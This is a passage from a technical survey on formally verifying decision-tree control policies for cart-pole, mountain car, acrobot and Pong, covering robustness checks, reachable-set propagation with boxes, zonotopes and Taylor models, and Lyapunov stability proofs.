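Instead of a closed-loop property, Bastani and colleagues checked local robustness, which requires no model. A policy π is ε-robust at a state s₀ if

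π(s) = π(s₀) for every s whose variables all differ from those of s₀ by at most ε.

To find the largest such ε, they calculated the distance from s₀ to every leaf region with a different action and took the smallest. They solved a linear program for each leaf, but *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a single pass through the tree is enough. Because a leaf region is a box, its distance from s₀ is the largest gap in any one variable.

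In the five-node cart-pole tree, for example, the action at θ = 0.01 and ω = 0 is "right". One "left" region begins at θ = −0.014, which is 0.024 away, and the other at ω = −0.201, which is 0.201 away. The action therefore stays the same as long as neither variable changes by as much as 0.024.

For the Atari tree, Bastani and colleagues carried out this calculation at five random states. It took just under 2.9 seconds per state, and the results ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. They also applied Reluplex, a verification tool for neural networks, to a neural-network policy at the same five states. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and did not finish the fifth within an hour. Larger trees also take longer to check. DAgger, the imitation method on which VIPER is based, needed a tree of 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, and checking it took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

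Robustness is useful when measurements are inexact. The Atari tree receives positions and velocities extracted from images, and errors smaller than ε at a given state do not change its action. But robustness does not show that the action is good. A policy that never moves the paddle is perfectly robust at every state, since no change in the input can alter its action, but it would play badly. Even a policy that always wins has to switch between actions somewhere, and its robustness is almost zero close to those boundaries.

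Robustness at one state also doesn't show what happens next, and whether a policy wins depends on all the states it reaches. In the cart-pole example, the push to the right changes ω from 0 to about −0.29 in one step, far outside the range in which the action is guaranteed to stay the same.

### Pong since 2018

No one appears to have published another closed-loop proof for a tree policy in a Pong-like game, and König and colleagues do not mention one in their November 2026 review of related work. Vasic and colleagues built tree policies that reached 21 points in Atari Pong, but they proved properties only for cart-pole. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a study in which people judged how easy Pong policies were to follow. *Code to Control* (2026) presents a short if-then program that predicts the ball's height five time steps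 ahead and moves the paddle towards it. The evidence for this program is its score of 18, so it sometimes loses a point.

The most similar proofs concern a ball that bounces straight up and down and must not come to rest. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) verifies neural networks that decide when to hit the ball. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) computes a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions, for the same kind of task. The player in these problems has to time its hits but does not have to move a paddle into position.

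Researchers may now be able to obtain the missing model of Atari Pong. The agent in *Memento 3* (2026) learns the game's dynamics by playing and writes them as explicit rules and executable code. In one session, it twice revised its rule for how the ball bounces off the paddles after observing more returns. If someone translated such rules into a formula, a solver could try to prove that a tree wins under them. The proof would apply to the real game only if the learned rules were accurate, and an agent's high score is weak evidence that they are. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), one agent scored 20.8, but a policy based on the agent's learned model of the game scored −11.6.

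## Computing reachable sets through the tree

Set propagation verifies a controller one control period at a time instead of writing its whole run as one formula. It starts with the set of all possible initial states and, for each period, calculates a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach next. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe up to the last period calculated. The recursive method of Chang and colleagues works roughly this way, but it needs a solver to find each box. Schilling and colleagues calculate the sets directly from the tree and the differential equations, which in 2023 gave them the first proofs about decision-tree policies in continuous time.

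### One control period

The algorithm keeps a list of sets still to explore, each with a time. At first, the list contains only the starting set, at time 0. The algorithm takes a set X off the list and computes which actions the tree outputs for the states in X.

The algorithm sends the whole set of states down the tree. At a node that tests x ≤ −0.37, for example, it finds the smallest and largest values of x in the set. If both are at most −0.37, the set takes the left branch, and if both are larger, it takes the right branch. If the threshold lies between them, the algorithm splits the set there and sends one piece down each branch. Every piece eventually reaches a leaf, which gives the action for that piece. If all the leaves a set reaches store the same action, the algorithm does not need to split it.

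The algorithm then moves each piece through the dynamics for one control period, holding the action constant. This produces a set Y, which covers the whole period, and a set Z, which covers only its last instant, when the controller takes its next reading. The algorithm adds Y to a record of all states reached and returns Z to the list with the new time. It stops when every set on the list has reached the time limit.

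The result is sound if both steps meet a condition:

- for every action u, the pieces labelled u together contain every state in X for which the tree outputs u;
- Y contains every state the system can be in during the period, and Z contains every state it can be in at the end.

If both conditions hold in every period, the record over-approximates the set of states that real runs visit. To prove a reach-avoid property, the algorithm checks that the record does not intersect the unsafe set and that every set at the final time lies inside the goal set. The last check assumes that runs stay in the goal set once they reach it.

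In principle, this method needs no time limit. If the reachable sets at some reading all lie inside sets the algorithm has already explored, no new states can be reached later, so the proof holds for all time. The cart-pole proof relies on this argument.

### Violations between readings

The sets Z are enough to continue the calculation, but not to prove safety in continuous time. Suppose the pole in the five-node cart-pole example leans right by 0.0596 radians and is swinging right at 0.13 radians per second. The tree outputs "right", which gives the pole an angular acceleration of about −13.7 radians per second squared. At the next reading, 0.02 seconds later, the pole leans by 0.0595 radians. Both readings are below 0.06, the limit that Schilling and colleagues set for this system. Between them, however, the pole keeps swinging right for about 0.01 seconds and reaches 0.0602 before the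 push stops it.

Checking Z alone would miss this violation, but the full algorithm finds it because Y includes the angle 0.0602. The mountain car model is discrete, so checking Z is enough.

### One step of mountain car

The mountain-car tree in Schilling and colleagues' appendix has four tests and five leaves. When the car is moving right (v > 0), the tree outputs "accelerate right" up to x = −0.37 and "coast" beyond it. When the car is moving left at a speed of 0.004 or more (v ≤ −0.004), the tree outputs "accelerate left". For velocities in between (−0.004 < v ≤ 0), the tree outputs "accelerate right" if x ≤ 0.391 and "accelerate left" otherwise.

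The proof starts with x between −0.505 and −0.445 and v = 0. All these states belong to the same leaf, so there is no split, and the action is "accelerate right". The first step is then

v₁ = 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3x₀)

x₁ = x₀ + v₁.

Interval arithmetic evaluates such formulas with ranges in place of numbers. Here cos(3x₀) lies between about 0.0558 and 0.2336, which puts v₁ in [0.000416, 0.000861]. To get the range of x₁, the method adds the two lower ends and the two upper ends:

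x₁ in [−0.505 + 0.000416, −0.445 + 0.000861] = [−0.504584, −0.444139].

The range of v₁ is exact, apart from rounding, but the range of x₁ is too wide because interval arithmetic treats x₀ and v₁ as independent, although x₀ determines v₁. The true range of x₁ is [−0.504139, −0.444584]. The computed lower bound of −0.504584 would require the car that starts furthest to the left to gain the least speed, but that car gains the most, because it starts closest to the bottom of the valley, where the slope is gentlest.

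Even a box with the exact ranges would lose information, as the boxes between blocks do in the recursive method. The true set of states after one step is a thin curve that runs from the position −0.504139 with speed 0.000861 to the position −0.444584 with speed 0.000416, but the next step starts from the whole rectangle around it. Repeating the calculation for a second step gives these widths for the range of x:

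| | True width | Width from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0600 | 0.0600 |
| After one step | 0.0596 | 0.0604 |
| After two steps | 0.0587 | 0.0613 |

The cars move closer together because those on the left are faster, but the boxes get wider. The boxes exceed the true width by 1.5% after one step and 4.5% after two.

### The wrapping effect

Errors of this kind accumulate because each step has to enclose the extra states left over from the step before. This is called the wrapping effect, and it can be severe even when the dynamics do not stretch the set. For example, a square that turns by 45° in every step never changes size, but after one step the smallest upright box around it is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. Turning that box by 45° and enclosing it again gives a box twice as wide as the original square. After eight steps the real square is back where it started,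 but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, explain that for linear systems the error in the computed reachable set normally shrinks with the time step, but generally does not if the algorithm simplifies the set after every step. For linear systems, this problem can be avoided by reordering the calculation so that simplified sets never go through the dynamics again. The reordering does not work for nonlinear systems because it relies on calculating the effects of the starting state and of disturbances separately and adding them up.

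Another remedy is to start with smaller sets. Schilling and colleagues suggest dividing the starting set so that each part lies entirely on one side of a threshold when the controller takes a reading. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies a related idea to neural-network controllers in a verifier called CLIPPER. CLIPPER normally works step by step, so it may fail to prove a difficult reach-avoid property. When a check fails, it recalculates the set at that step using expressions that preserve the correlation between steps. It can also divide the set at a chosen step into cells and restart from each one, in which case the proof succeeds only if every cell passes.

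### Zonotopes and Taylor models

A zonotope is a set that can record how variables depend on each other. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_m, called generators, and contains all the points

c + α₁g₁ + … + α_m g_m, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1.

In the plane, a zonotope with two generators is a parallelogram. The mountain-car starting set needs only one generator, because the speed is zero and the position is x₀ = −0.475 + 0.03α. Replacing the cosine with its tangent at the midpoint gives

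v₁ = 0.000637 − 0.000223α + e

x₁ = −0.474363 + 0.029777α + e,

where e lies between 0 and 0.0000018 and covers the error of the tangent. The same α appears in both lines with opposite signs, so the zonotope records that cars further to the right are slower. The range of x₁ is now too wide by only about 0.000001, compared with 0.0009 for the box.

If the dynamics are affine (linear plus a constant), the verifier can compute the new zonotope exactly by transforming the centre and each generator. For other dynamics, it needs an error term such as e. Each error term adds a generator, so verifiers regularly replace the smallest generators with a box, which brings back some of the wrapping effect.

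Taylor models use a polynomial in place of the linear expression. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial, a range for its variables, and an interval that covers the difference between the polynomial and the true function. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan (2012), in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, give the example dx/dt = 1 + x², with a starting value x₀ between 0 and 0.5 and a time t between 0 and 0.1. The polynomial of order 4 is

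x₀ + t + x₀²t + x₀t² + t³/3.

For x₀ = 0.5 and t = 0.1, the polynomial gives 0.6303, while the exact solution is 0.6320. The error is largest here, so the interval [0, 0.0018] covers it everywhere in the range. Most differential equations have no exact solution to compare with, so the algorithm finds the interval by guessing. It inserts the polynomial plus the guessed interval into the differential equation and integrates. If the resulting error lies within the guessed interval, the guess is valid. Otherwise, the algorithm tries a larger interval.

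Schilling and colleagues get both sets they need from a single Taylor model, because time is a variable in its polynomial. Substituting the whole control period for t gives Y, and substituting only its last instant gives Z.

A zonotope corresponds to a Taylor model of order 1, but Taylor models of higher order can also represent curved sets. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) introduces another type of curved set, which generalises both zonotopes and Taylor models, and reports a substantially smaller wrapping effect for nonlinear systems.

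### Cutting a set at a threshold

Boxes have an important advantage for decision trees because a threshold on a single variable splits a box exactly into two smaller boxes. If the threshold cuts a corner off a parallelogram, the pieces are a triangle and a pentagon. Neither is a zonotope, because zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, so the verifier has to enclose each piece in a larger zonotope.

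For Taylor models, the cut imposes a condition on the values of a polynomial. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan point out that attaching this condition to the model makes later calculations cumbersome, and it is unclear how to do arithmetic with such a model. They use two workarounds. The first removes starting states and times that cannot lead to the required side of the threshold. The second temporarily converts the model into a simpler set, such as a zonotope, and cuts that.

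Schilling and colleagues use a simpler method in which they enclose a Taylor model in a box as soon as a threshold cuts it, then cut the box. If the mountain-car tree had a threshold at x = −0.47, it would cut the set of states after the first step. Cars to the left of this threshold have speeds of at least 0.000604, but the left part of the box contains speeds down to 0.000416. According to Schilling and colleagues, most of the error in their method comes from these cuts. A tree that often switches between actions is therefore harder to verify than one whose thresholds the sets rarely cross.

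| Type of set | Cut at a threshold | Affine motion | Nonlinear motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | exact | usually too large | usually too large |
| Zonotope | usually too large | exact | linear approximation plus error |
| Taylor model | usually too large | exact except for the error interval | polynomial approximation plus error |
| Hybrid zonotope | exact | exact | needs an approximation |

The hybrid zonotopes in the last row are zonotopes in which some α's can only be −1 or 1 and linear equations link the α's. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) notes that linear maps, intersections and unions of hybrid zonotopes are also hybrid zonotopes. This would make both steps of the algorithm exact for a decision tree with affine dynamics.

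The hard computation comes when the verifier checks a property of the set, such as whether it touches the unsafe region. *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026), which uses these sets for a controller that is affine in each region, explains that such checks are mixed-integer programs. A set with b two-valued α's can represent a union of up to 2ᵇ ordinary pieces, and the solver may have to search through them. The solver therefore still has to handle the choice of leaves, as it does in the MILP encoding of an unrolled system, but not until the verifier checks the set.

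Schilling and colleagues plan to try constrained polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets and be cut exactly. Althoff and colleagues report in their comparison that linear and quadratic maps of these sets can also be computed exactly. The cart-pole and acrobot dynamics contain sines and cosines, so some approximation would remain.

### Avoiding cuts altogether

A verifier can also work with sets so small that no threshold cuts them. Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani (2019) developed such a method in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers* for discrete-time systems whose dynamics are affine in each region. They chose small sets because a set that spans several regions splits into pieces, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

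Their algorithm picks a random state and simulates the system until it reaches the goal, leaves the permitted area, or enters a region the algorithm has already classified. It then uses a linear program to expand each point of this run into a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The constraints require each polytope to stay within one leaf region and one region of the dynamics, and to map exactly onto the next polytope. The states in these polytopes are therefore either all safe or all unsafe. Repeating this gradually produces a map of the safe and unsafe starting states, without over-approximation.

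Sadraddini and colleagues tested this on an inverted pendulum next to a springy wall, with VIPER trees of several depths. The map showed that the trees handled contact with the wall very well but did badly when the pendulum leaned away from the wall and moved slowly, because constant actions were not precise enough to bring it back to the goal. The method is not guaranteed to finish. The polytopes become small near thresholds, and the completeness proof guarantees only that the unclassified area shrinks towards zero as the number of samples increases. States from which the system neither reaches the goal nor leaves the permitted area remain unclassified.

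### Why a general tool stalled

Tools for analysing systems that switch between differential equations existed long before 2023. They usually take a hybrid automaton as input, which is a list of modes, each with its own differential equation, and conditions for jumping from one mode to another. Schilling and colleagues translated their tree-controlled systems into this form, with one mode per action and a clock that restarts in every control period. For the five-node cart-pole tree, the condition for jumping to the mode "left" is

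clock = 0.02 and (θ ≤ −0.014, or θ > −0.014 and ω ≤ −0.201).

They gave these automata to JuliaReach, a general reachability tool. For cart-pole, it took 22 seconds to process the first four of 25 control periods. In the fifth, it had to split a set for the first time, reported numerical instability and made no further progress. The researchers stopped it after several minutes. (The usual cart-pole starting set crosses θ = −0.014 and needs a split at the very first reading, so this test presumably used a smaller set or a fixed first action.)

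The comparison is informative because Schilling and colleagues built their verifier on JuliaReach and use its Taylor-model code, so the two programs differ in how they treat the tree. The general tool does not use the fact that jumps happen only every 0.02 seconds, so it has to find the jump times by intersecting sets with the jump conditions. It also examines every possible jump, and each intersection takes a lot of computation and adds error. The specialised algorithm evaluates the tree only at the control times and follows only the branches that the current set can take, usually just one.

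This result comes from one tool and one encoding of the automaton, so it does not show that general tools always fail on controllers with thresholds. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan analysed an insulin controller whose dose depends on whether blood glucose is below, between or above two thresholds. Their automaton had nine modes and four variables, and analysing six hours of treatment took 2,138 seconds, including 663 for intersections. But their controller reacts to glucose continuously, while the cart-pole tree can change its action 50 times per second.

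### The mountain-car and acrobot proofs

For mountain car, Schilling and colleagues proved that every run from their starting set reaches the goal within 132 steps, out of the 200 allowed. The paper's table gives a run time of 7 seconds, averaged over ten runs on a laptop, but the text gives 16 seconds.

However, the tree printed in the appendix does not behave as the theorem claims. With the printed thresholds and equations, a car that starts at x = −0.445 first turns round near x = −0.36. It then rolls left at less than 0.004 per step, so the tree keeps outputting "accelerate right", which cancels most of the pull of the slope. The car reaches a leftward speed of only about 0.0023, turns round again and stays trapped on this part of the hill. The most likely explanation is a misprint in the figure. The researchers have published their code, which is a safer source for the tree when reproducing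 the proof.

König and colleagues have since retrained trees and verified them for the whole official range of starting positions. Their version of mountain car has continuously adjustable engine force and a goal at x = 0.45.

Acrobot is a pair of rods joined end to end that hangs from a fixed point. The controller can apply a torque in either direction or none, and has to swing the free end up to a given height. The four state variables are the angle θ₁ of the first rod, the angle θ₂ of the second rod relative to the first, and their angular velocities. The goal is

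−cos θ₁ − cos(θ₁ + θ₂) > 1.

Schilling and colleagues verified two trees, one with seven nodes and one with nine. Both test only the angular velocities and always apply a torque in one direction or the other. The controller takes a reading every 0.2 time units, and the limit is 100 time units. The run times for the two trees are 101 and 113 seconds in the table, but 100 and 112 in the text.

The starting set for this proof consists of only a single state and a separate box in which each angle varies by 0.001 radians (0.06°), with both rods at rest. The dynamics are strongly nonlinear, and Schilling and colleagues mention that the analysis requires high precision. The proof shows that the method can follow this system through a complete swing-up, but it covers almost none of the positions from which a learned controller would normally have to start.

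The verifier may also have mishandled the angles. The acrobot tree takes the sine and cosine of each angle as inputs, so the algorithm converts each set before sending it down the tree and converts the pieces back after a split. The appendix recovers θ₁ as the arccosine of its cosine, which makes negative angles positive, and θ₁ is about −0.07 in the starting box. The formula for θ₂ uses the sine of the wrong angle. If the code contains these formulas, the sets after a split could miss reachable states, and the proof would have a gap. A safe alternative, which the appendix already recommends for transformations that have no inverse, is to keep the whole original set for each branch, although this includes some extra states.

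### The verifier in VESPA

VESPA (König and colleagues, November 2026) uses set propagation for discrete-time systems. The verifier normally represents the reachable states as a collection of boxes. In each step, it intersects every box with every leaf region, applies the leaf's action using interval arithmetic, and checks whether any new box extends outside the safe set. It can also use zonotopes. König and colleagues chose boxes for cart-pole, where the trees switch actions often and exact cuts matter most, and zonotopes for mountain car, where position and velocity depend strongly on each other.

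Since each box can split into several pieces, the number of boxes can grow rapidly. General tools often merge several sets into one larger set to limit this growth, but Althoff and colleagues warn that merging can make the error grow very quickly. The VESPA verifier deletes duplicates and any box that lies entirely inside another, provided that both result from the same action, and never merges sets. The deletions lose no reachable states, because every state reachable from the smaller box is also reachable from the larger one. They would be sound even without the same-action condition, because a state's future does not depend on the previous action. The verifier probably needs the condition because it records each box's past actions and uses them to trace violations back to earlier states.

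Rounding can also introduce errors. The verifier runs on graphics processors and uses 32-bit numbers, which have only about seven significant digits. If it rounded the upper end of a box down, the box could exclude a reachable state, and a "safe" verdict would no longer be a proof. The verifier therefore rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, which makes every box slightly larger than necessary but guarantees that rounding excludes no reachable state. For zonotopes, it limits the number of generators to 24 and encloses the smallest ones in a box when there are more.

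To measure how much too large the boxes are, König and colleagues picked 18,581 boxes at random from their cart-pole verifications and moved each one forward one step. They compared each result with the smallest box around the true set of next states, which they estimated by sampling many points. The median excess was between 0.001% and 0.02% of the width, depending on the variable. In the mountain-car example above, the excess was 1.5%. Cart-pole is easier to bound tightly because the new angle is the old angle plus 0.02 times the old angular velocity, and interval arithmetic is exact when each variable appears only once in a formula, as here.

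However, this measurement compares one box with another, so it leaves out the part of the error that comes from unreachable states inside the smallest box. Those states also go into the next step, and some may cross a threshold and receive a different action.

Another test by König and colleagues suggests that the total error matters over many steps. For 18 cart-pole trees, they took the part of the starting set that led to the first apparent violation, divided it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each box separately. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes remained safe beyond the step at which the original verification had failed, so the original violations at those steps were spurious.

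For mountain car, the verifier divides the starting range into 16,384 intervals and uses a zonotope for each. König and colleagues measured the over-approximation error with six trees and a coarser division into 1,024 intervals. For 2,737 of the 6,144 combinations of tree and interval, the verifier failed to prove that the car reaches the goal. Simulations found a run that misses the goal in 2,698 of these, so over-approximation caused at most 39 of the failures.

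## Stability of the cart-pole: staying upright and converging

Two published proofs about cart-pole trees hold for all time. Schilling and colleagues proved in 2023 that the pole never leans more than 0.06 radians under the five-node tree. Bastani and colleagues proved in 2018 that the cart and pole come to rest at the target under a tree with a different kind of leaf. No tree whose leaves contain only constant pushes, including the five-node tree, can bring them to rest there.

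### Why constant pushes never settle

With the standard constants, the pole's motion near upright is approximately

dω/dt = 15.78 θ − 14.63 u,

where u = 0 means no push. Without a push, a small lean grows at a rate of √15.78, or about 4 per second, which means that it doubles roughly every 0.17 seconds. A pole at rest that leans by only 0.001 radians (0.06°) passes the 12° limit after about 1.5 seconds.

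If the only actions are −1 and 1, the upright state is not an equilibrium, because the tree pushes there too. Adding a leaf with the action 0 makes it an equilibrium, but an unstable one. A tree with the actions −1, 0 and 1 cannot keep both θ and ω between −0.1 and 0.1 forever from every starting state near upright. One push lasts for a control period of 0.02 seconds and changes ω by about 0.29, of which gravity can cancel at most 0.03. Even after that, the change is larger than the permitted range, which is 0.2 wide. The tree could therefore never push without leaving the range, and without pushes the pole would fall.

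Weaker pushes only make the range smaller. A tree has finitely many leaves, so it has a weakest non-zero push, and the same argument applies to that push. A run converges only if it happens to reach the line ω = −3.97 θ exactly and receives no further push. On this line, the pole rises ever more slowly towards upright, but any deviation makes it fall.

Control theorists have known about this limitation for decades from studying quantised feedback, in which the controller receives rounded measurements or can choose from only a few actions. *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback* (Delchamps, 1990) showed that with quantised measurements, no control strategy makes every run of an unstable discrete-time linear system converge to zero. A decision tree with constant leaves is this type of controller because its action depends only on which box the state is in.

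### How close the pole can stay

Such a tree can achieve at most practical stability, in which the system stays forever within a small set around the target without converging to it. Fagnani and Zampieri define this in *Nested Strategies for the Quantized Feedback Stabilization* using two intervals, I and a smaller interval J inside it. The system must never leave either interval once inside, and every run that starts in I must eventually enter J.

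They study the one-variable system xₖ₊₁ = a xₖ + uₖ with a > 1. The cart-pole contains such a system in the variable z = θ + ω/3.97, which grows by about 8.3% per control period when the controller applies no force, so a ≈ 1.083. A full push changes z by about 0.077. The other combination, θ − ω/3.97, shrinks by itself. If |z| exceeds about 0.93, a full push can no longer keep the pole from falling, at least in the linear model.

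Fagnani and Zampieri's "logarithmic" strategy pushes x towards zero with a fixed strength until x enters J, then switches to a weaker pair of pushes for a still smaller interval, and so on. Each pair of pushes shrinks the interval by a factor of

(a + 1)/(a − 1),

which is about 25 for the cart-pole. Full pushes therefore bring z to within about 0.037 of zero. Keeping it there requires weaker pushes, because a full push at z = 0 would overshoot to 0.077 on the other side. A second pair, 25 times weaker, brings z to within about 0.0015. Each stage takes about 13 control periods on average if the starting values are evenly spread. However many pairs the controller has, the last interval still has a positive width. An ordinary decision tree would also need many leaves to follow this strategy closely, since it cannot test z directly and has to approximate a slanted boundary with steps.

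A leaf with the action 0 around the target leads to small, persistent oscillations. Stepan, Milton and Insperger (2017), in *Quantization improves stabilization of dynamical systems with delayed feedback*, analyse the system

xₖ₊₁ = a xₖ − b h Int(xₖ/h),

where Int rounds towards zero and h is the size of the rounding step. For |x| < h, the controller does nothing and x grows by the factor a. Once x passes h, the controller pushes it back by bh. If b is slightly larger than a but no larger than a², x ends up between −ah and ah and stays there. A stronger push makes matters worse near the target. If b is between a² and a + 1, each correction overshoots so far that x never again comes within (b − a²)h of zero. In both cases, the size of the oscillations is proportional to h. Stepan and colleagues connect this with people balancing a stick on a fingertip, who do not notice a lean of less than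 1 to 3 degrees.

Papadopoulos, Terraneo and colleagues (2017), in *Switched control for quantized feedback systems*, describe two ways from earlier work to recover true convergence. The first is to make the rounding finer as the state approaches the target, which Brockett and Liberzon (2000) introduced in *Quantized Feedback Stabilization of Linear Systems* by changing the quantiser's sensitivity while the system runs. The controller then has to remember the current sensitivity, which a decision tree cannot do. The second is to use infinitely many levels that become ever finer near zero, which would require infinitely many constant leaves. A single leaf containing a linear function of the state has the same advantage, because its action shrinks smoothly to zero at the target. Bastani and colleagues used leaves of this kind.

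### Reachable sets that stop growing

The bound for the five-node tree comes from set propagation. Let Xₖ be the set of states the closed loop can be in at reading k. If, for some k,

Xₖ ⊆ X₀ ∪ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁,

then the system cannot reach anything new at later readings. Every state in Xₖ also belongs to an earlier set, and the verifier has already calculated where the states in that set go next. All their successors are in X₁ to Xₖ, and therefore in the union on the right. The same reasoning applies to every later reading, so the union is an inductive invariant. Mathematicians call this situation a fixed point.

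When the sets are over-approximations, they can include states that no real run reaches, and Xₖ might lie among those states. The argument therefore holds only if the verifier has also computed the successors of these extra states. Schilling and colleagues' algorithm does this because it always propagates the whole computed set.

The comparison is valid only for sets at the readings, because between readings the future also depends on which push the controller is holding and for how much longer. A state halfway through a push to the left can have the same θ and ω as a state at a reading where the tree chooses "right", but the two then evolve differently. For the states between readings, the verifier uses the sets it recorded over whole control periods. If all these sets satisfy |θ| ≤ 0.06, the fixed point extends the bound to all time.

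Checking whether one Taylor model lies inside a union of others is hard, and a safe answer would require under-approximating the sets in the union. Schilling and colleagues avoid this by checking for a fixed point only after a threshold has cut a set, because the resulting pieces are boxes, which are easy to compare. These cuts are the main source of error in their method, but they also make a proof for all time possible.

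### The bound of 0.06 radians

The proof starts from two boxes of states. The first is the standard starting range, and Schilling and colleagues added the second to make the problem harder. In the second box, the cart is at rest in the centre, with θ between −0.025 and 0.025 and ω between −0.2 and 0.2. They chose the limit of 0.06 after simulating runs from the corners of the boxes and from 100 random states. Some of these runs came close to the limit. The verifier then covered 25 control periods, or half a second, and found a fixed point. The run time is 15 seconds in the paper's table and 40 seconds in the text.

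The text also gives the limit as ±0.06°, but the unit must be radians, because the starting range extends to 0.05 radians (2.9°), which already exceeds 0.06°.

A more serious problem is that the theorem may not describe the standard pole, because the denominator of the pole's equation in the appendix has +5/11 where the standard model has −1/22. The standard 1/22 is 0.05/1.1, the pole's mass times its half-length divided by the total mass, while the printed 5/11 is 0.5/1.1, which omits the pole's mass of 0.1 and has the wrong sign. The cart's equation, printed next to it, has the correct 1/22. With the printed denominator, a small lean grows at a rate of about 3 per second instead of 4, and each push has only 55% of its usual effect on ω.

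These differences partly cancel, because the pole in the printed formula falls more slowly but also responds less to the controller. The largest lean occurs when the pole starts leaning left. The tree pushes left until θ passes −0.014, which swings the pole to the right. Because the tree acts only at readings, it may keep pushing left for most of another period. In the linearised standard model, the pole swings furthest, to about 0.057, when it starts near θ = −0.042 and ω = 0.05. With the printed formula, the worst case is about 0.056. The bound of 0.06 therefore probably holds for the standard cart-pole too, but this calculation ignores the nonlinear terms and is not a proof. Rerunning the published code with the standard denominator would settle whether the bound holds.

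### The cart drifts away

The fixed point exists only for θ and ω. This is enough for a proof about the pole because neither depends on the cart's position or velocity. If the tree tested the cart's position, or the model included friction that depended on the cart's velocity, the verifier would need a fixed point in all four variables.

It would be unlikely to find one, because the cart probably accelerates off the track. To keep the pole from falling while it leans at a small average angle, the cart must accelerate in the direction of the lean at 9.8 times that angle. The tree's thresholds are off-centre, so the average lean need not be zero. In a step-by-step calculation with the linearised standard model, starting from the worst case above, the pole soon jitters around a lean of about 0.01 radians to the left. The cart then accelerates left at about 0.1 units per second squared and passes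 the end of the track, 2.4 units from the centre, after roughly eight seconds.

"Balancing the pole forever" is therefore easier than the standard task, in which the cart must also stay on the track. When König and colleagues included the track limits, they verified an average of at least 92.7 steps, even after retraining their trees.

### Lyapunov functions

To prove convergence, researchers usually look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a system with friction. For a target at 0 and a region U around it, the function V must satisfy three conditions:

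- V(0) = 0;
- V(s) > 0 for every other state s in U;
- dV/dt < 0 along the motion from every state in U except 0.

If U is the set of states where V(s) ≤ ρ for some number ρ, a run that starts in U cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above ρ. V keeps falling until the system reaches the target, so U is part of the region of attraction. The proof doesn't require computing individual runs or setting a time limit.

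A simplified example with only the pole shows how this works. Suppose a leaf contains the linear function u = 2.17 θ + 0.547 ω, which pushes in the direction in which the pole is leaning or swinging. Substituting this into the linearised equation gives

dω/dt = −16 θ − 8 ω.

A suitable function is

V = 336 θ² + 16 θω + 17 ω².

Differentiating V and inserting dθ/dt = ω and the equation for dω/dt gives

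dV/dt = −256 (θ² + ω²),

which is negative everywhere except at θ = ω = 0. This controller therefore brings the linearised pole to rest upright from any starting state.

The same function V shows what happens if the controller can only approximate this push. *Quantized control via locational optimization* derives the general result for linear systems with quantised measurements. Its bound guarantees a decrease in V only outside a ball around the target whose radius is proportional to the error. In the example, if the actual push differs from the linear one by at most δ, V falls wherever √(θ² + ω²) is greater than about 2.15 δ, which would prove practical stability. With pushes in steps of one hundredth of the full force, δ is at most 0.005 and the radius is about 0.011.

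If the controller can only push at full force, δ is close to 1 near the target and the radius is more than 2. This bound is useless because the pole would have fallen long before the state got that far from the target. The analysis of the five-node tree therefore had to follow the actual sequence of pushes.

### A tree with linear leaves

Bastani and colleagues first tried to prove stability for an ordinary VIPER tree. The tree had a perfect score of 200 on cart-pole but was not stable, and neither was the neural network it imitated. The reward only requires the pole to stay above a certain height, so training does not encourage the controller to converge. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of learning methods and their guarantees, which lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning.

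Bastani and colleagues therefore changed the teacher to a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller calculated from a linear model. It minimises a total penalty that grows with the square of the deviation from the target and the square of the force, and its action is a linear function of the state. They used the plain LQR where no state variable exceeded 0.05, and elsewhere an iterative version that plans 50 steps ahead and repeats the calculation three times. Both versions require a model of the system, which the proof needs anyway.

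The resulting tree has three nodes: one test of a single variable and two leaves. Each leaf contains a linear function of the state, and the force can take any value up to a maximum. The tree also scored 200.

For the proof, they used a function of the form V(s) = sᵀPs, where P is a table of 4 × 4 coefficients. In the pole example, P has the rows (336, 8) and (8, 17). The first step is to find a P that works for the linearised closed loop ds/dt = As:

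sᵀPs ≥ ‖s‖² and sᵀPAs ≤ −‖s‖² for all s.

Here ‖s‖² is the sum of the squares of the state variables. The first inequality makes V positive away from the target, and the second makes V decrease, since dV/dt = 2sᵀPAs.

The second step returns to the nonlinear system ds/dt = f(s) and looks for the largest ρ for which V falls throughout the region V(s) < ρ. Bastani and colleagues maximise ρ subject to

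λ(s) · sᵀPf(s) + (ρ − V(s)) ‖s‖² ≤ 0 and λ(s) ≥ 0 for all s,

where λ is a quadratic function that the solver can choose. Inside the region, ρ − V(s) is positive, so the second term is positive everywhere except at the target. The sum can then be at most zero only if the first term is negative, which means that sᵀPf(s) is negative and V is falling. Outside the region, the second term is negative, and V may rise to some extent. (The paper's explanation has these two cases the wrong way round, but the formula is correct.)

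These conditions must hold for infinitely many states. If f is a polynomial, each condition can be written as a requirement that some polynomial is never negative. The solver proves this by writing that polynomial as a sum of squares. Finding the squares is a convex optimisation problem, so any local optimum is also global. Since P is already fixed, the unknowns ρ and λ appear only linearly, and one run of the solver finds the best ρ.

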